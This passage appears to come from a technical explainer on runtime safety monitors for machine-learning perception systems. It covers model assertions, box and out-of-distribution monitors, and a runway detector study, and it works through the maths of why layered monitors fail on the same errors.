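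The envelope's designers need a map that shows test coverage and, for each region, the number of independent trials and the upper limit on the failure rate. For snow, the map would show 20 images and an upper limit of 14%, even though the detector made no errors on them. The airline could then keep the detector out of snowy airports until it had more snow images, or rely on a pilot there.

Monitors also need thresholds, and how well a threshold will perform is uncertain. If a developer sets a threshold so that a monitor rejects 5 of 100 correct outputs, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. The developer should check the threshold on fresh data, because it will usually perform better on the images used to choose it than on new ones. It may also not suit another site. In the sepsis study, the threshold for catching 60% of cases was 37 at Emory but 14 in Michigan,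 so a Michigan hospital using Emory's threshold would have caught fewer than 60%, even with the same model.

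## How can a system watch for failures that are already known?

Testing can show that a detector sometimes stops detecting the runway for a few frames. In flight, nobody has the right answer for each image, so a monitor can't check the output against it and must instead look for signs that usually accompany the error. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four sources of such signs: a second sensor or model, knowledge of what is physically possible, changes in the output over time, and activity inside the network.

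### From a vanishing car to a working check

While building software to analyse traffic video, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020, *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*) found that the boxes around cars flickered, appearing in one frame, disappearing in the next and reappearing in the one after. The detector was trained on still photographs, which may explain why its output varied from frame to frame.

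Real cars don't vanish for a tenth of a second, so software can recognise the gap as an error without knowing the right answer. Kang and colleagues call such a check a *model assertion*. It is a small function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how wrong something seems. Their rule lets an object appear or disappear within a set time, but not appear, disappear and appear again. A simple version for gaps looks like this:

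```
tracks = empty list            # cars seen so far

for each frame number n:
    for each box the detector outputs in frame n:
        track = the track whose last box overlaps this box most
        if there is no track, or the overlap is below 30%:
            add a new track with last_box = box, last_frame = n
        else:
            missing = n - track.last_frame - 1
            if 1 <= missing <= N:
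                raise an alarm
            track.last_box = box
            track.last_frame = n
```

`N` is the longest gap, in frames, that counts as flicker. At ten frames a second, a limit of one second gives `N = 10`. A lower limit misses longer dropouts, while a higher one flags cars that really passed behind a lorry. The right limit depends on the subject. Kang and colleagues suggest one second for television footage and 30 seconds for software that distinguishes walking from cycling. They left the flicker check out of their tests on a driving dataset because the footage had only two frames a second.

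Developers can test the check by inserting faults. They take a recording in which the detector followed every car correctly, delete one car's box from a few consecutive frames, and see whether the alarm goes off. Any alarm on the unaltered recording is a false alarm.

The test should vary the length of the gap and the speed of the car. Suppose a car's box is 100 pixels wide and moves 15 pixels sideways per frame. After two missing frames, the car has moved 45 pixels since its last box. The old and new boxes share 55 of the 145 pixels they span, or 38%, and the check raises an alarm. After three missing frames, the overlap is 40 of 160 pixels, or 25%. The check treats the returning car as a new one and raises no alarm, even though `N` allows for gaps of ten frames. One remedy is to predict the car's current position and compare the new box with that.

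Another weakness is that the alarm comes only when the car reappears. With a three-frame gap, that is 0.3 seconds after the first missed frame, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time. If the object never reappears, there is no alarm. Cheng and colleagues warn that a car may then be too close to the object to stop by the time anything detects the error. Developers could add a check that raises an alarm once an object has been missing for three frames without having reached the edge of the picture. This suits a runway, which should stay in view throughout the approach, but in traffic it would raise many false alarms because vehicles often hide one another.

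Kang and colleagues examined 50 alarms from their flicker check on a street video. The detector was wrong in 48 of them, and in the other two the software had linked the boxes incorrectly. A second check, for objects that appear too briefly, correctly flagged detector errors in 44 of 50 alarms. The team did not measure how many errors the checks missed. Some of the errors the checks caught ranked at the 94th percentile of the detector's confidence, so a monitor that rejected only uncertain outputs would have accepted them.

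Developers can also use the alarms to help remove the failure. Kang and colleagues filled in missing boxes from neighbouring frames and retrained the detector on 1,000 frames, 750 of which the flicker check had flagged. Its mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors, rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without any new human labels. Developers then have to retest the detector and its monitors, as after any retraining.

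### Checks on the picture and the output

Some failures can be anticipated from the input before the model runs. Kaakai and Raffi (*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, 2023) built a monitor for a model that inspects photographs of welds on car axles at a Renault factory. They altered the brightness and blur of test images, found where the model's score dropped sharply, and set the monitor's limits there. These limits are a better guide to error than those of the runway system's OOD detector, which depend on what is rare in the training set.

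LNE, an independent French testing body, tested the weld monitor on 11,000 images. Depending on the type of fault, the monitor caught 90% to 100% of the images with moderate or heavy degradation, but 21% to 32% of its alarms were for images with little or nothing wrong. That share would be higher in a factory where bad images are rarer than in the test. LNE counted an alarm as correct if the image was bad, whether or not the model had misjudged the weld, so the figures don't show how many of the model's errors the monitor caught.

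*Plausibility rules* examine the output instead. Kang and colleagues flag any spot where three vehicle boxes overlap heavily, and all 50 of the alarms they examined were real errors. For a runway, the size of the box is a natural thing to check. If the camera's focal length is $f$ pixels, a runway of width $W$ at distance $d$ should span about

$$w=\frac{fW}{d}$$

pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide spans about 8 pixels from 3 nautical miles away and 45 pixels from 1 km. A box 45 pixels wide at 3 nautical miles is almost certainly around something else. The rule needs the distance from another source, such as satellite navigation, and it would accept a box of the right size around a road.

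Developers can also take the limits from data. Cheng and colleagues describe a method that divides the image into regions and records the sizes and positions of the training objects in each. The method raises an alarm when a new bounding box matches none of them.

Other rules link several properties of an object. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier trained separate networks to recognise the type, colour and shape of German traffic signs. Their rules define which combinations are possible. For instance, a stop sign must be a red octagon. The networks can output 1,720 combinations, and the rules allow 43 of them.

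In one test, the first network labelled a partly hidden sign "keep right" with 96% confidence. The other two networks correctly reported a yellow square, and the rules rejected the output because a keep-right sign is a blue circle. The rules can't reject an object whose colour and shape happen to fit the label, so they accepted a round blue object that was not a traffic sign.

Rules of this kind also depend on the networks that supply the facts. Kirchheim and colleagues tried a similar system on photographs of monkeys, apes and lemurs. Of the familiar images that it rejected, 47% had the wrong label, compared with 19% of all familiar images. The system therefore picked out errors better than chance, but 53% of these rejections were false alarms.

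### Comparing outputs over time and between sensors

The flicker check is a consistency rule, and Kang and colleagues wrote another for a network that classifies heart rhythms. Cardiology guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The rule therefore raises an alarm if the network switches from one rhythm to another and back within 30 seconds, because the network has probably made an error. The team examined 50 alarms and found that the network had made an error in all of them.

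Consistency rules can't detect an error that stays the same from frame to frame, such as a detector repeatedly drawing its box around the same taxiway. Kaakai and Raffi worry more about persistent errors than isolated ones, because engineers usually design critical systems so that no single wrong output can cause an accident. A long run of wrong outputs is more likely to coincide with another fault.

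A second sensor may reveal a persistent error. Kang and colleagues used separate detection networks for a self-driving car's camera and its lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Their check projects the lidar network's boxes onto the camera image and counts those that overlap no box from the camera network. At least one network was wrong in 49 of 50 alarms.

Such an alarm doesn't identify the faulty sensor. In one case both networks were wrong, as the camera network had missed a car and the lidar network had overestimated the size of a truck. The simplest version of the check starts from the lidar boxes, so it overlooks objects that only the camera network reports and objects that both networks miss.

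A second sensor is most useful for checking geometry. A lidar, for example, can confirm that something is standing in the road. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) that simple sensor signals can't check a purely semantic task such as classification. For such tasks, developers can compare the outputs of several models on the same image, though this requires running every model.

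### Box monitors

A rule requires someone to describe the error in advance. A *box monitor* learns from examples how the inside of the network normally behaves when the answer is right. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, proposed it for image classifiers. Developers run the trained network on its training images, keep the features of those it classified correctly, and record the smallest and largest value of each feature for each class. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) writes such a box as

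$$\mathcal{B}=\prod_i\Big[\min_{x\in D}\phi_i(x),\ \max_{x\in D}\phi_i(x)\Big],$$

where $\phi_i(x)$ is the $i$-th feature of image $x$ and $D$ is the set of recorded examples. In operation, Henzinger and colleagues' monitor looks up the class that the network predicts and accepts the output only if every feature is within the range for that class.

In a small example from their paper, one class has two features with ranges of 0 to 0.04 and 0.27 to 0.39. If the network assigns an image to this class and the features are 0.02 and 0.30, the monitor accepts the output. If they are 0.02 and 0.45, it rejects the output, although 0.45 would be normal for the second feature in the other class. The check needs only two comparisons per feature and took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop.

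An output can be wrong even when its features are inside the box. Suppose two features are always both high or both low when the network is correct. A box around all the examples also includes combinations of one high and one low value, which never occurred in those examples. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting the examples of each class into clusters and drawing a box around each cluster.

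Larger boxes cause fewer false alarms but can miss more errors. In a test with five known and five unknown handwritten digits, enlarging every box by 9% eliminated the false alarms. The traffic-sign data had fewer than 1,000 training examples per class, too few to show the full normal range, so the team enlarged those boxes by 10%.

A box monitor uses the network's own features, so it may miss the network's mistakes. In Li and colleagues' small network, for example, dogs had much the same features as cats. If the network labelled a dog as a cat, the dog's features would probably fall inside the box for cats, and the monitor would accept the wrong label.

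### Predicting silent failures

A detector that misses a person may output nothing, so plausibility rules have no box to examine. A flicker check can't help either if the detector never found the person. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict these silent failures from a single image. They used the object detector YOLOv8 and labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed even one person in it.

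Their monitor compares two descriptions of the image. One comes from YOLOv8's internal features. The other comes from DINO, a *vision foundation model*, meaning a large network that learned general visual features, in this case from unlabelled images. A small additional network turns each description into a list of 64 numbers, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the monitor computes their cosine similarity:

$$s=\frac{e_1\cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1\rVert\,\lVert e_2\rVert}.$$

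The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Training raised the similarity for safe images and lowered it for unsafe ones. The monitor rejects an image if its similarity is below a threshold, which the researchers set so that the monitor would reject 5% of safe images. Two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the researchers expected the monitor to reject unfamiliar images by default.

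The main test used 2,693 ordinary photographs containing 10,777 people. Further tests used images with bad weather and images in five artistic styles, such as sketches and cartoons. For each monitor, the table shows the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found in the images the monitor accepted. KNN and ViM are OOD detectors that use YOLOv8's features.

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Sketches | Average of six unfamiliar domains |
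|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 24.9 | 29.1 |
| KNN | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| ViM | 65.5 | 67.3 | 34.1 | 32.4 |
| Classifier using DINO features only | 69.1 | 65.2 | 26.3 | 30.0 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor | 84.5 | 71.4 | 29.5 | 34.2 |

On ordinary photographs, the new monitor raised the figure from 64.3% to 84.5%, while the OOD detectors barely changed it. Their AUROC for separating safe from unsafe images was 53% to 54%, close to chance, compared with 93% for the new monitor. The detector being monitored evidently missed many people in photographs that did not look unusual.

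The comparison favours the new monitor because it trained on examples of YOLOv8's failures and the OOD detectors did not. The classifier that used the same failure labels but only DINO features reached 69.1%. An ordinary classifier that used both sets of features, in place of the cosine similarity, reached 83.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from combining failure labels with both sets of features, and very little from the cosine similarity.

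It is hard to judge what 84.5% means for safety because Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how many images the monitor rejected. A detector probably misses most people in crowds. A monitor that rejected nearly every crowded image would raise the percentage but leave many people to the fallback. The researchers also chose the threshold using images YOLOv8 had trained on, so the false alarm rate on new images may not be 5%.

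The monitor was much less effective on unfamiliar images. Across the six domains, YOLOv8 still missed about two-thirds of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for novel visual domains as well, which contradicts its results. On sketches, both OOD detectors did better. The monitor was expected to reject unfamiliar images by default but evidently did not do so reliably, which shows that a learned predictor can itself fail on unfamiliar inputs.

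The monitor also has to run a second large network on each image. Zimmermann and colleagues have not measured the delay this adds, but they suggest checking only every few frames of a video.

### Which threats do monitors address?

Ferreira and colleagues divide the threats to a perception system into errors on familiar inputs, objects from classes the model wasn't trained on, covariate shifts, known objects with unfamiliar attributes, and deliberate attacks. The survey uses "semantic shift" only for known objects with unfamiliar attributes, such as an overturned truck.

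Different threats need different monitors. Limits on input quality work well for faulty sensors and poor light, but they can miss an unknown object in a sharp picture. A backup camera helps when the main one fails, but the overturned truck is just as unfamiliar to the model in images from either camera. An attack may fool a general-purpose monitor along with the model, so it needs its own check, such as compressing the image slightly and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

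Researchers usually evaluate monitors by creating threats on purpose. They leave some classes out of training and show them to the model later, add noise to images, change the weather in a driving simulator, or attack the model. They then count the monitor's misses and false alarms. Ferreira and colleagues agree with Guérin and colleagues that these counts should be based on the model's errors. They also cite their own earlier benchmark, in which several monitors did poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

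Counting errors on stored images gives every error the same weight. Mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change what a car does, whereas missing a pedestrian could be fatal. Some researchers therefore run the same simulated journeys with and without a monitor, and count the dangerous events it prevents and the unnecessary interventions it causes. In one study of an aircraft that taxied using a neural network, a system of monitors kept the aircraft on the runway in every test case where the network would have caused it to leave. The survey also cites a study in which simulation exposed safety violations that offline tests had missed.

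### Written rules or learned monitors?

Engineers can read a written rule, check its logic and test it at its limits. Each of Kang and colleagues' checks took at most 60 lines of code. A safety assessor can check that the traffic-sign rules cover all 43 signs. Engineers can also write rules about time in a formal logic and have software check the video against them, although Cheng and colleagues report that one such tool slows down sharply when a frame contains many objects.

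A verified rule can still give a wrong result if the facts it relies on are wrong. The stop-sign rule, for example, will raise a false alarm if the colour network mistakes red for orange. Rules also cover only the failures that someone has listed. Developers can add rules as they discover failures, and Kirchheim and colleagues prove that a new rule never makes the system accept a combination it previously rejected. They conclude that adding rules may make a system less usable but not less safe. This holds only if rejecting an output is safe.

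Learned monitors can catch errors that nobody has described, but they are much harder to verify. Cheng and colleagues describe a partial solution based on box monitors. Engineers use verification software to prove that no combination of feature values inside the box can make the network's remaining layers produce a listed dangerous output, such as a sharp turn. This is far easier than verifying the whole network, because the software can ignore the image and the earlier layers. In operation, the monitor checks whether the features are inside the box. If they are, the proof rules out the listed outputs, but it doesn't show that the network has interpreted the image correctly.

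Rules suit dangerous failures that have a clear sign, and learned monitors suit errors that are harder to describe. Either kind is more useful if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the model, a property Kaakai and Raffi list among their design principles. Kirchheim and colleagues used separate networks for type, colour and shape because they suspected that networks with shared layers would make related errors. But all three networks learned from the same collection of traffic-sign images, so a gap in that collection could still affect them all.

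## How much do the layers catch when they are combined?

If two monitors each miss 20% of a model's errors and their misses are independent, both will miss $0.2\times 0.2=4\%$. But some errors are usually harder to detect than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy, so that each monitor misses only 2% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 38%. Each monitor still misses 20% overall, but the share that both miss is

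$$\tfrac12(0.02)^2+\tfrac12(0.38)^2\approx 7.2\%,$$

nearly twice the predicted figure. This happens even though the monitors miss errors independently within each group. If the first monitor misses an error, the error is probably a hard one, and the second monitor then has a 36% chance of missing it too.

More generally, let $m$ be the chance that a monitor misses a given kind of error. If $m$ is the same for both monitors, then

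$$P(\text{both miss})=E[m^2]=(E[m])^2+\mathrm{Var}(m).$$

In the example, the average is 0.2 and the variance is $0.18^2=0.0324$, which accounts for the extra 3.2 percentage points. The relative gap widens with more monitors. With three such monitors, 2.7% of errors would get past all three, whereas independence predicts 0.8%.

A common-cause failure is the extreme case, in which a single condition defeats every safeguard. If 1% of errors come from such a condition, at least 1% of errors will get through, regardless of the number of safeguards. Three independent monitors that each miss 10% of the remaining errors would let through about 1.1% of all errors, compared with 0.1% if there were no common cause.

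### Evidence from redundant software

This mathematics comes from research on ordinary software. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered what share of all the programs people might write would fail on each input. They proved that the programs fail independently only if this share is the same for practically every input, so low failure rates are not evidence of independence.

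In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. A single program fails about twice in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would fail over 100,000 times less often than a single program. Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, it fails only about 100 times less often, and the system needs 17 programs instead of five to get below one failure in a billion. They assumed the percentages of programs that fail on each input because nobody had measured them.

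Voting can even make matters worse. If 60% of programs get an input wrong, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely. Monitors avoid this problem if any one of them can reject an output, because an extra monitor can't turn a rejection into an acceptance. However, adding monitors this way also causes more false alarms.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether real programs fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on another million inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

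However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The paper's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. Others remembered that three points lie on a line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot the case of 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and some programs from different universities failed on the same inputs. The students had worked separately but still found the same parts of the problem hard.

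Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original result, which came from one small application, showed that engineers should not assume that versions fail independently when they calculate reliability. It did not show that using multiple versions is useless.

### Three monitors around a runway detector

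Dario and colleagues measured a combination of monitors directly. They trained their runway detector, a small version of the YOLOv5 network, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five other runways. All of these images were from inside the approach cone. The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, each showing exactly one runway. The test set also included images from outside the cone, which the envelope monitor should reject.

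The envelope monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, the OOD monitor checked four properties of the image, and a box monitor checked the network's last-layer values for each detection. A rejection by any of the three was enough to discard the image.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced the three measures that the experiment used. In the simple form that Dario and colleagues adopted, each is a share of all $n$ images:

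$$\text{safety gain}=\frac{\text{errors rejected}}{n},\qquad \text{residual hazard}=\frac{\text{errors accepted}}{n},$$

$$\text{availability cost}=\frac{\text{correct outputs rejected}}{n}.$$

An image counts as an error if the network misses the runway or draws any wrong box. Safety gain plus residual hazard equals the network's error rate, and safety gain plus availability cost equals the share of images rejected. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same measures for a monitor in a car.

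| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Envelope | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Envelope and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Envelope and box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| OOD and box | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

The three monitors together cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, so they caught 48% of the errors, but they also discarded correct outputs on 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the combined gains are close to the sums of the separate ones. They also say that availability is too low for a safety-critical system.

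### Would random rejection do as well?

Any rule that rejects images will reject some errors, even if it tosses a coin. Dario and colleagues don't compare their monitors with chance, but their table contains the necessary figures. The three monitors together reject $0.097+0.311=40.8\%$ of images. Rejecting the same share at random would leave a residual hazard of

$$0.202\times(1-0.408)\approx 0.120.$$

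The monitors left 0.105. Random rejection would therefore have achieved about 85% of their safety gain.

A pilot would care most about how often an accepted output is wrong. Without monitors, the network is wrong on 20.2% of images. All three monitors together accept 59.2% of images, and 10.5% of all images are accepted errors, so the error rate among accepted images is $0.105/0.592=17.7\%$. The monitors nearly halve the residual hazard, but the outputs they accept are barely more reliable than before.

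The next table applies the same calculations to the separate monitors and to the best pair.

| Monitors | Images rejected | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Hazard after random rejection | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 20.5% | 23% | 20% | 0.161 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 20% | 19% | 0.163 | 19.9% |
| Box | 10.6% | 20% | 8% | 0.181 | 18.1% |
| Envelope and box | 27.7% | 37% | 25% | 0.146 | 17.6% |
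| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 39% | 0.120 | 17.7% |

On ordinary images, the envelope and OOD monitors did hardly better than chance. The envelope monitor rejected 23% of errors and 20% of correct outputs, a difference that could easily be luck with only about 447 errors in the test. Many of the images also show the same runways, which weakens the evidence further. The box monitor did much better, rejecting errors more than twice as often as correct outputs.

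Adding the OOD monitor to the other two did no better on these images than rejecting outputs at random. It discarded about 18% of the remaining errors and about 18% of the remaining correct outputs, so the error rate among accepted images barely changed.

This result is not unusual. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, 2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than a random monitor.

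The main problem here is that each monitor is weak, rather than common-cause failure. Multiplying the three monitors' miss rates, which assumes that their misses are independent, predicts a residual hazard of 0.100, close to the observed 0.105. The monitors overlap little, but this is poor evidence that they complement one another, because random rejections don't overlap much either. Three monitors that rejected images at random, at the same rates as these three, would together catch about 42% of the errors.

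These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the envelope monitor, which enforces a decision about where to use the network and isn't designed to predict errors. An aircraft on a normal approach would seldom leave the cone, so the monitor would reject far fewer images in service than in this test. Among the images inside the cone, the OOD and box monitors together caught 33% of the errors and rejected 24% of the correct outputs.

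Even so, the cone was a poor guide to where this network fails, with an error rate of 22% outside it and 20% inside. On DLR's drone, by contrast, the detector found a far larger share of its targets once the team excluded images from outside the envelope. The drone had flown at up to 1.6 times the model's maximum height and 1.5 times its maximum speed. How useful an envelope monitor is therefore depends on how steeply performance falls at the boundary, which developers can measure by testing on both sides of it.

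### Errors without a box

A simpler check, flagging every image in which the network drew no box, might have caught nearly as many errors as all three monitors. Every test image contained a runway, so any image without a box was an error. The network found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of its boxes were correct. It therefore missed about 484 runways but drew only about 260 wrong boxes, so it must have drawn no box in at least 224 images, or 10% of the test set.

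The exact number is uncertain because the published figures don't quite agree. Missing 21.9% of the runways should produce an error rate of at least 21.9%, but the table gives 20.2%. The lower figure implies that at least about 8% of the images had no box. A rule that rejected them would still have caught at least 40% of the errors with no false alarms on this test. The box monitor examines the values behind each box, so it had nothing to examine in these images. It evidently accepted most of them, since it caught errors on only 4% of the test set.

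In service, the rule would raise false alarms whenever no runway was in view. The envelope monitor could prevent many of these by checking from the aircraft's position whether a runway should be visible. The experiment counts a missing box and a wrong one as equal hazards, which is debatable because a missing box gives the autopilot no position instead of a false one.

### Results on damaged images

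The OOD monitor appears to perform much better on damaged images. Dario and colleagues altered all 2,212 test images with extra brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths, which gave 15 conditions. The aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the envelope monitor could not detect the damage. The percentages below come from the published results for six of the 15 conditions.

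| Damage | Network's error rate | Images the OOD monitor rejected | Errors the OOD monitor caught | Errors the box monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 28% | 81% | 85% | 23% |
| Defocus blur, small | 25% | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Fog, large | 29% | 95% | 96% | 27% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 19% | 16% | 16% |
| Noise, large | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% |

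In five of the 15 conditions, the OOD monitor removed the entire hazard by rejecting every image. This is sensible under heavy noise, where the network got 82% of the images wrong. It is harder to justify under the mildest noise, where the monitor rejected nearly every image even though the network was right on 68% of them. Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such damage is rare.

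The OOD monitor also helps less when noisy images are rare. If 1% of images had medium noise and the rest were like the ordinary test images, the monitor would reject all the noisy ones along with 19% of the others, so only about one in 20 rejected images would be noisy. A looser threshold might still catch strong noise while rejecting fewer ordinary images, but the published results cover only one setting.

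Medium-strength frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the OOD monitor caught only 16% of the errors and rejected 22% of the correct outputs. The network's error rate was therefore slightly higher on the images the monitor accepted than on the full set.

The box monitor missed most of the errors in all 15 conditions. Under the heaviest noise, it rejected 6% of the errors and 46% of the correct outputs, which is far worse than chance. This may be because the noise made the network miss many runways without drawing a box, which left the monitor with little to check except the network's few successes.

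### When does the order matter?

Dario and colleagues run the envelope and OOD monitors before the network, because neither needs the network's output. This saves computation, since the network never processes images these monitors reject. They also recommend removing clearly unfamiliar images before the box monitor, which handles them badly. In their experiment, however, the order can't affect which images the system accepts, because an image must pass all three monitors.

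The safety gain attributed to each monitor does depend on the order of the monitors. The OOD monitor's gain is 0.041 on its own, 0.028 after the envelope monitor, and 0.023 after both of the others. A developer deciding whether to keep a monitor should look at its gain after all the others, along with the false alarms it adds.

The order of the monitors can also change the final result in other designs. If developers set the box monitor's threshold using only images that the earlier monitors accepted, the threshold may no longer be suitable when they move that monitor to the front. If an earlier monitor discards two frames, a flicker check that compares successive frames may treat the gap as a lost runway and raise a second alarm, unless the software passes on the reason the frames are missing.

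### Which differences between layers help?

Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). The same idea applies to two monitors A and B that find different errors hard. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are their chances of missing each kind of error, then

$$P(\text{both miss})=E[m_A]\,E[m_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(m_A,m_B).$$

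The covariance is positive if the monitors tend to miss the same errors and negative if one tends to catch the errors the other misses. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, a negative covariance makes a combination more reliable than it would be if the monitors failed independently.

If monitor B in the opening example instead missed 38% of the errors that are easy for A and 2% of those that are hard for A, each monitor would still miss 20% of errors overall. But only $0.02\times0.38\approx0.8\%$ of errors would get past both, compared with 7.2% in the original example.

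Small differences in how people build the layers may not be enough to prevent shared failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in the development environment would do little to reduce them. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe a stronger approach called *functional diversity*, in which subsystems differ as much as possible in their physical principles, inputs and technology. For example, an aircraft might have several instruments that estimate its altitude in different ways.

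The envelope monitor in the runway system has this kind of independence from the camera, because its inputs could come from satellite navigation and motion sensors, which a dirty lens would not affect. The network, the OOD monitor and the box monitor all depend on the same camera and the same training images. The two monitors still differ usefully in how they process the image, as the heavy noise showed, but both could miss a fault that left the image looking normal. Adding more OOD scores calculated from the same network also has limited value. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, found that some of 28 scores were redundant and that combining more than four added almost nothing.

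Even identical copies of a program can sometimes recover from a failure if their inputs differ slightly. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same program slightly out of step. This arrangement tolerated 82% of software failures. In a later test on programs from the Knight and Leveson experiment, researchers altered the input slightly after a failure and tried again. Depending on the fault, the program failed again between 0% and 99% of the time. The next video frame could similarly let a runway detector recover from an error that affects one frame, but not from one that persists throughout the approach.

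Diversity can also have drawbacks besides extra development work. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 because keeping them separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication also protects against mistakes in the requirements.

### Measuring the overlap

To measure the overlap, developers run every monitor on the same test inputs, even those that another monitor has already rejected, and record each decision. For the model's errors, they can then calculate

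$$R=\frac{P(\text{both miss})}{P(\text{A misses})\,P(\text{B misses})}.$$

If $R$ is 1, the monitors miss errors independently; a higher value means they tend to miss the same errors, and a lower value means they tend to miss different ones. For the two monitors in the opening example, $R$ is $0.072/0.04=1.8$. For the OOD and box monitors on ordinary runway images, it is about 1.01.

Developers should make the same comparison for correct outputs. Ideally, two monitors miss different errors but raise their false alarms on the same images, so that combining them adds few false alarms. The OOD and box monitors, however, raised few false alarms on the same images. Together they rejected correct outputs on 20.2% of images, only slightly less than the sum of their separate rates, 21.6%.

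The decisions also show whether two alarms are a stronger sign of error than one. The published totals imply that about 2.4% of the ordinary images set off both the OOD and box monitors, and that the network was wrong on roughly 40% of those, twice its usual error rate. A system that discards an image after any single alarm does not use this information.

Evaluators should measure overlap separately for each important condition, because an average across conditions can hide a shared weakness. Under medium frosted blur, for instance, the OOD and box monitors each caught only 16% of the errors, and together they caught 29%.

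Measuring overlap is much harder when the monitors are good. If two monitors each miss 1% of errors independently, both will miss only one error in 10,000, and an accurate model may not produce enough errors in any feasible test to confirm a rate that low. Developers then also have to look for shared causes of missed errors. They can list what the monitors have in common, such as a camera, a clock or a training set, and make each shared item fail to see whether both monitors still work.

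### Stronger monitors and changing models

Combining monitors can work well if each one is informative. *ReAP* (2026) combines a monitor that detects signs of failure in a robot's current state with one that predicts the consequences of the robot's planned actions. The system raises an alarm if either monitor does. This rule beat both separate monitors on one of the paper's accuracy scores in all four settings tested, and it also detected failures sooner.

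On three real tasks, the paper reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm. Random alarms would score 50% however often they occurred. The combined monitor scored 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. By the same measure, the three runway monitors together would score about 55%, slightly less than the box monitor alone. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the gap suggests that not every combination performs as weakly as the runway detector's. The robot's predictor takes 81 milliseconds to run, compared with 67 milliseconds for the robot's control network.

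A good result for one version of a model may not hold after developers improve the model. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and paired it with a monitor that detected obstacles with lidar and applied the brakes. They tested five versions of the network, from successive stages of its training, with the same monitor on the same 2,400 trips.

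In light traffic without the monitor, the second version of the network crashed 0.50 times per kilometre and the fifth 0.29 times. With the monitor, the crash rate rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.125 per kilometre, because the share of crashes that the monitor prevented fell from 76% to 57%. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor but 18% more often with it. Training had mostly removed the crashes that the monitor could have prevented.

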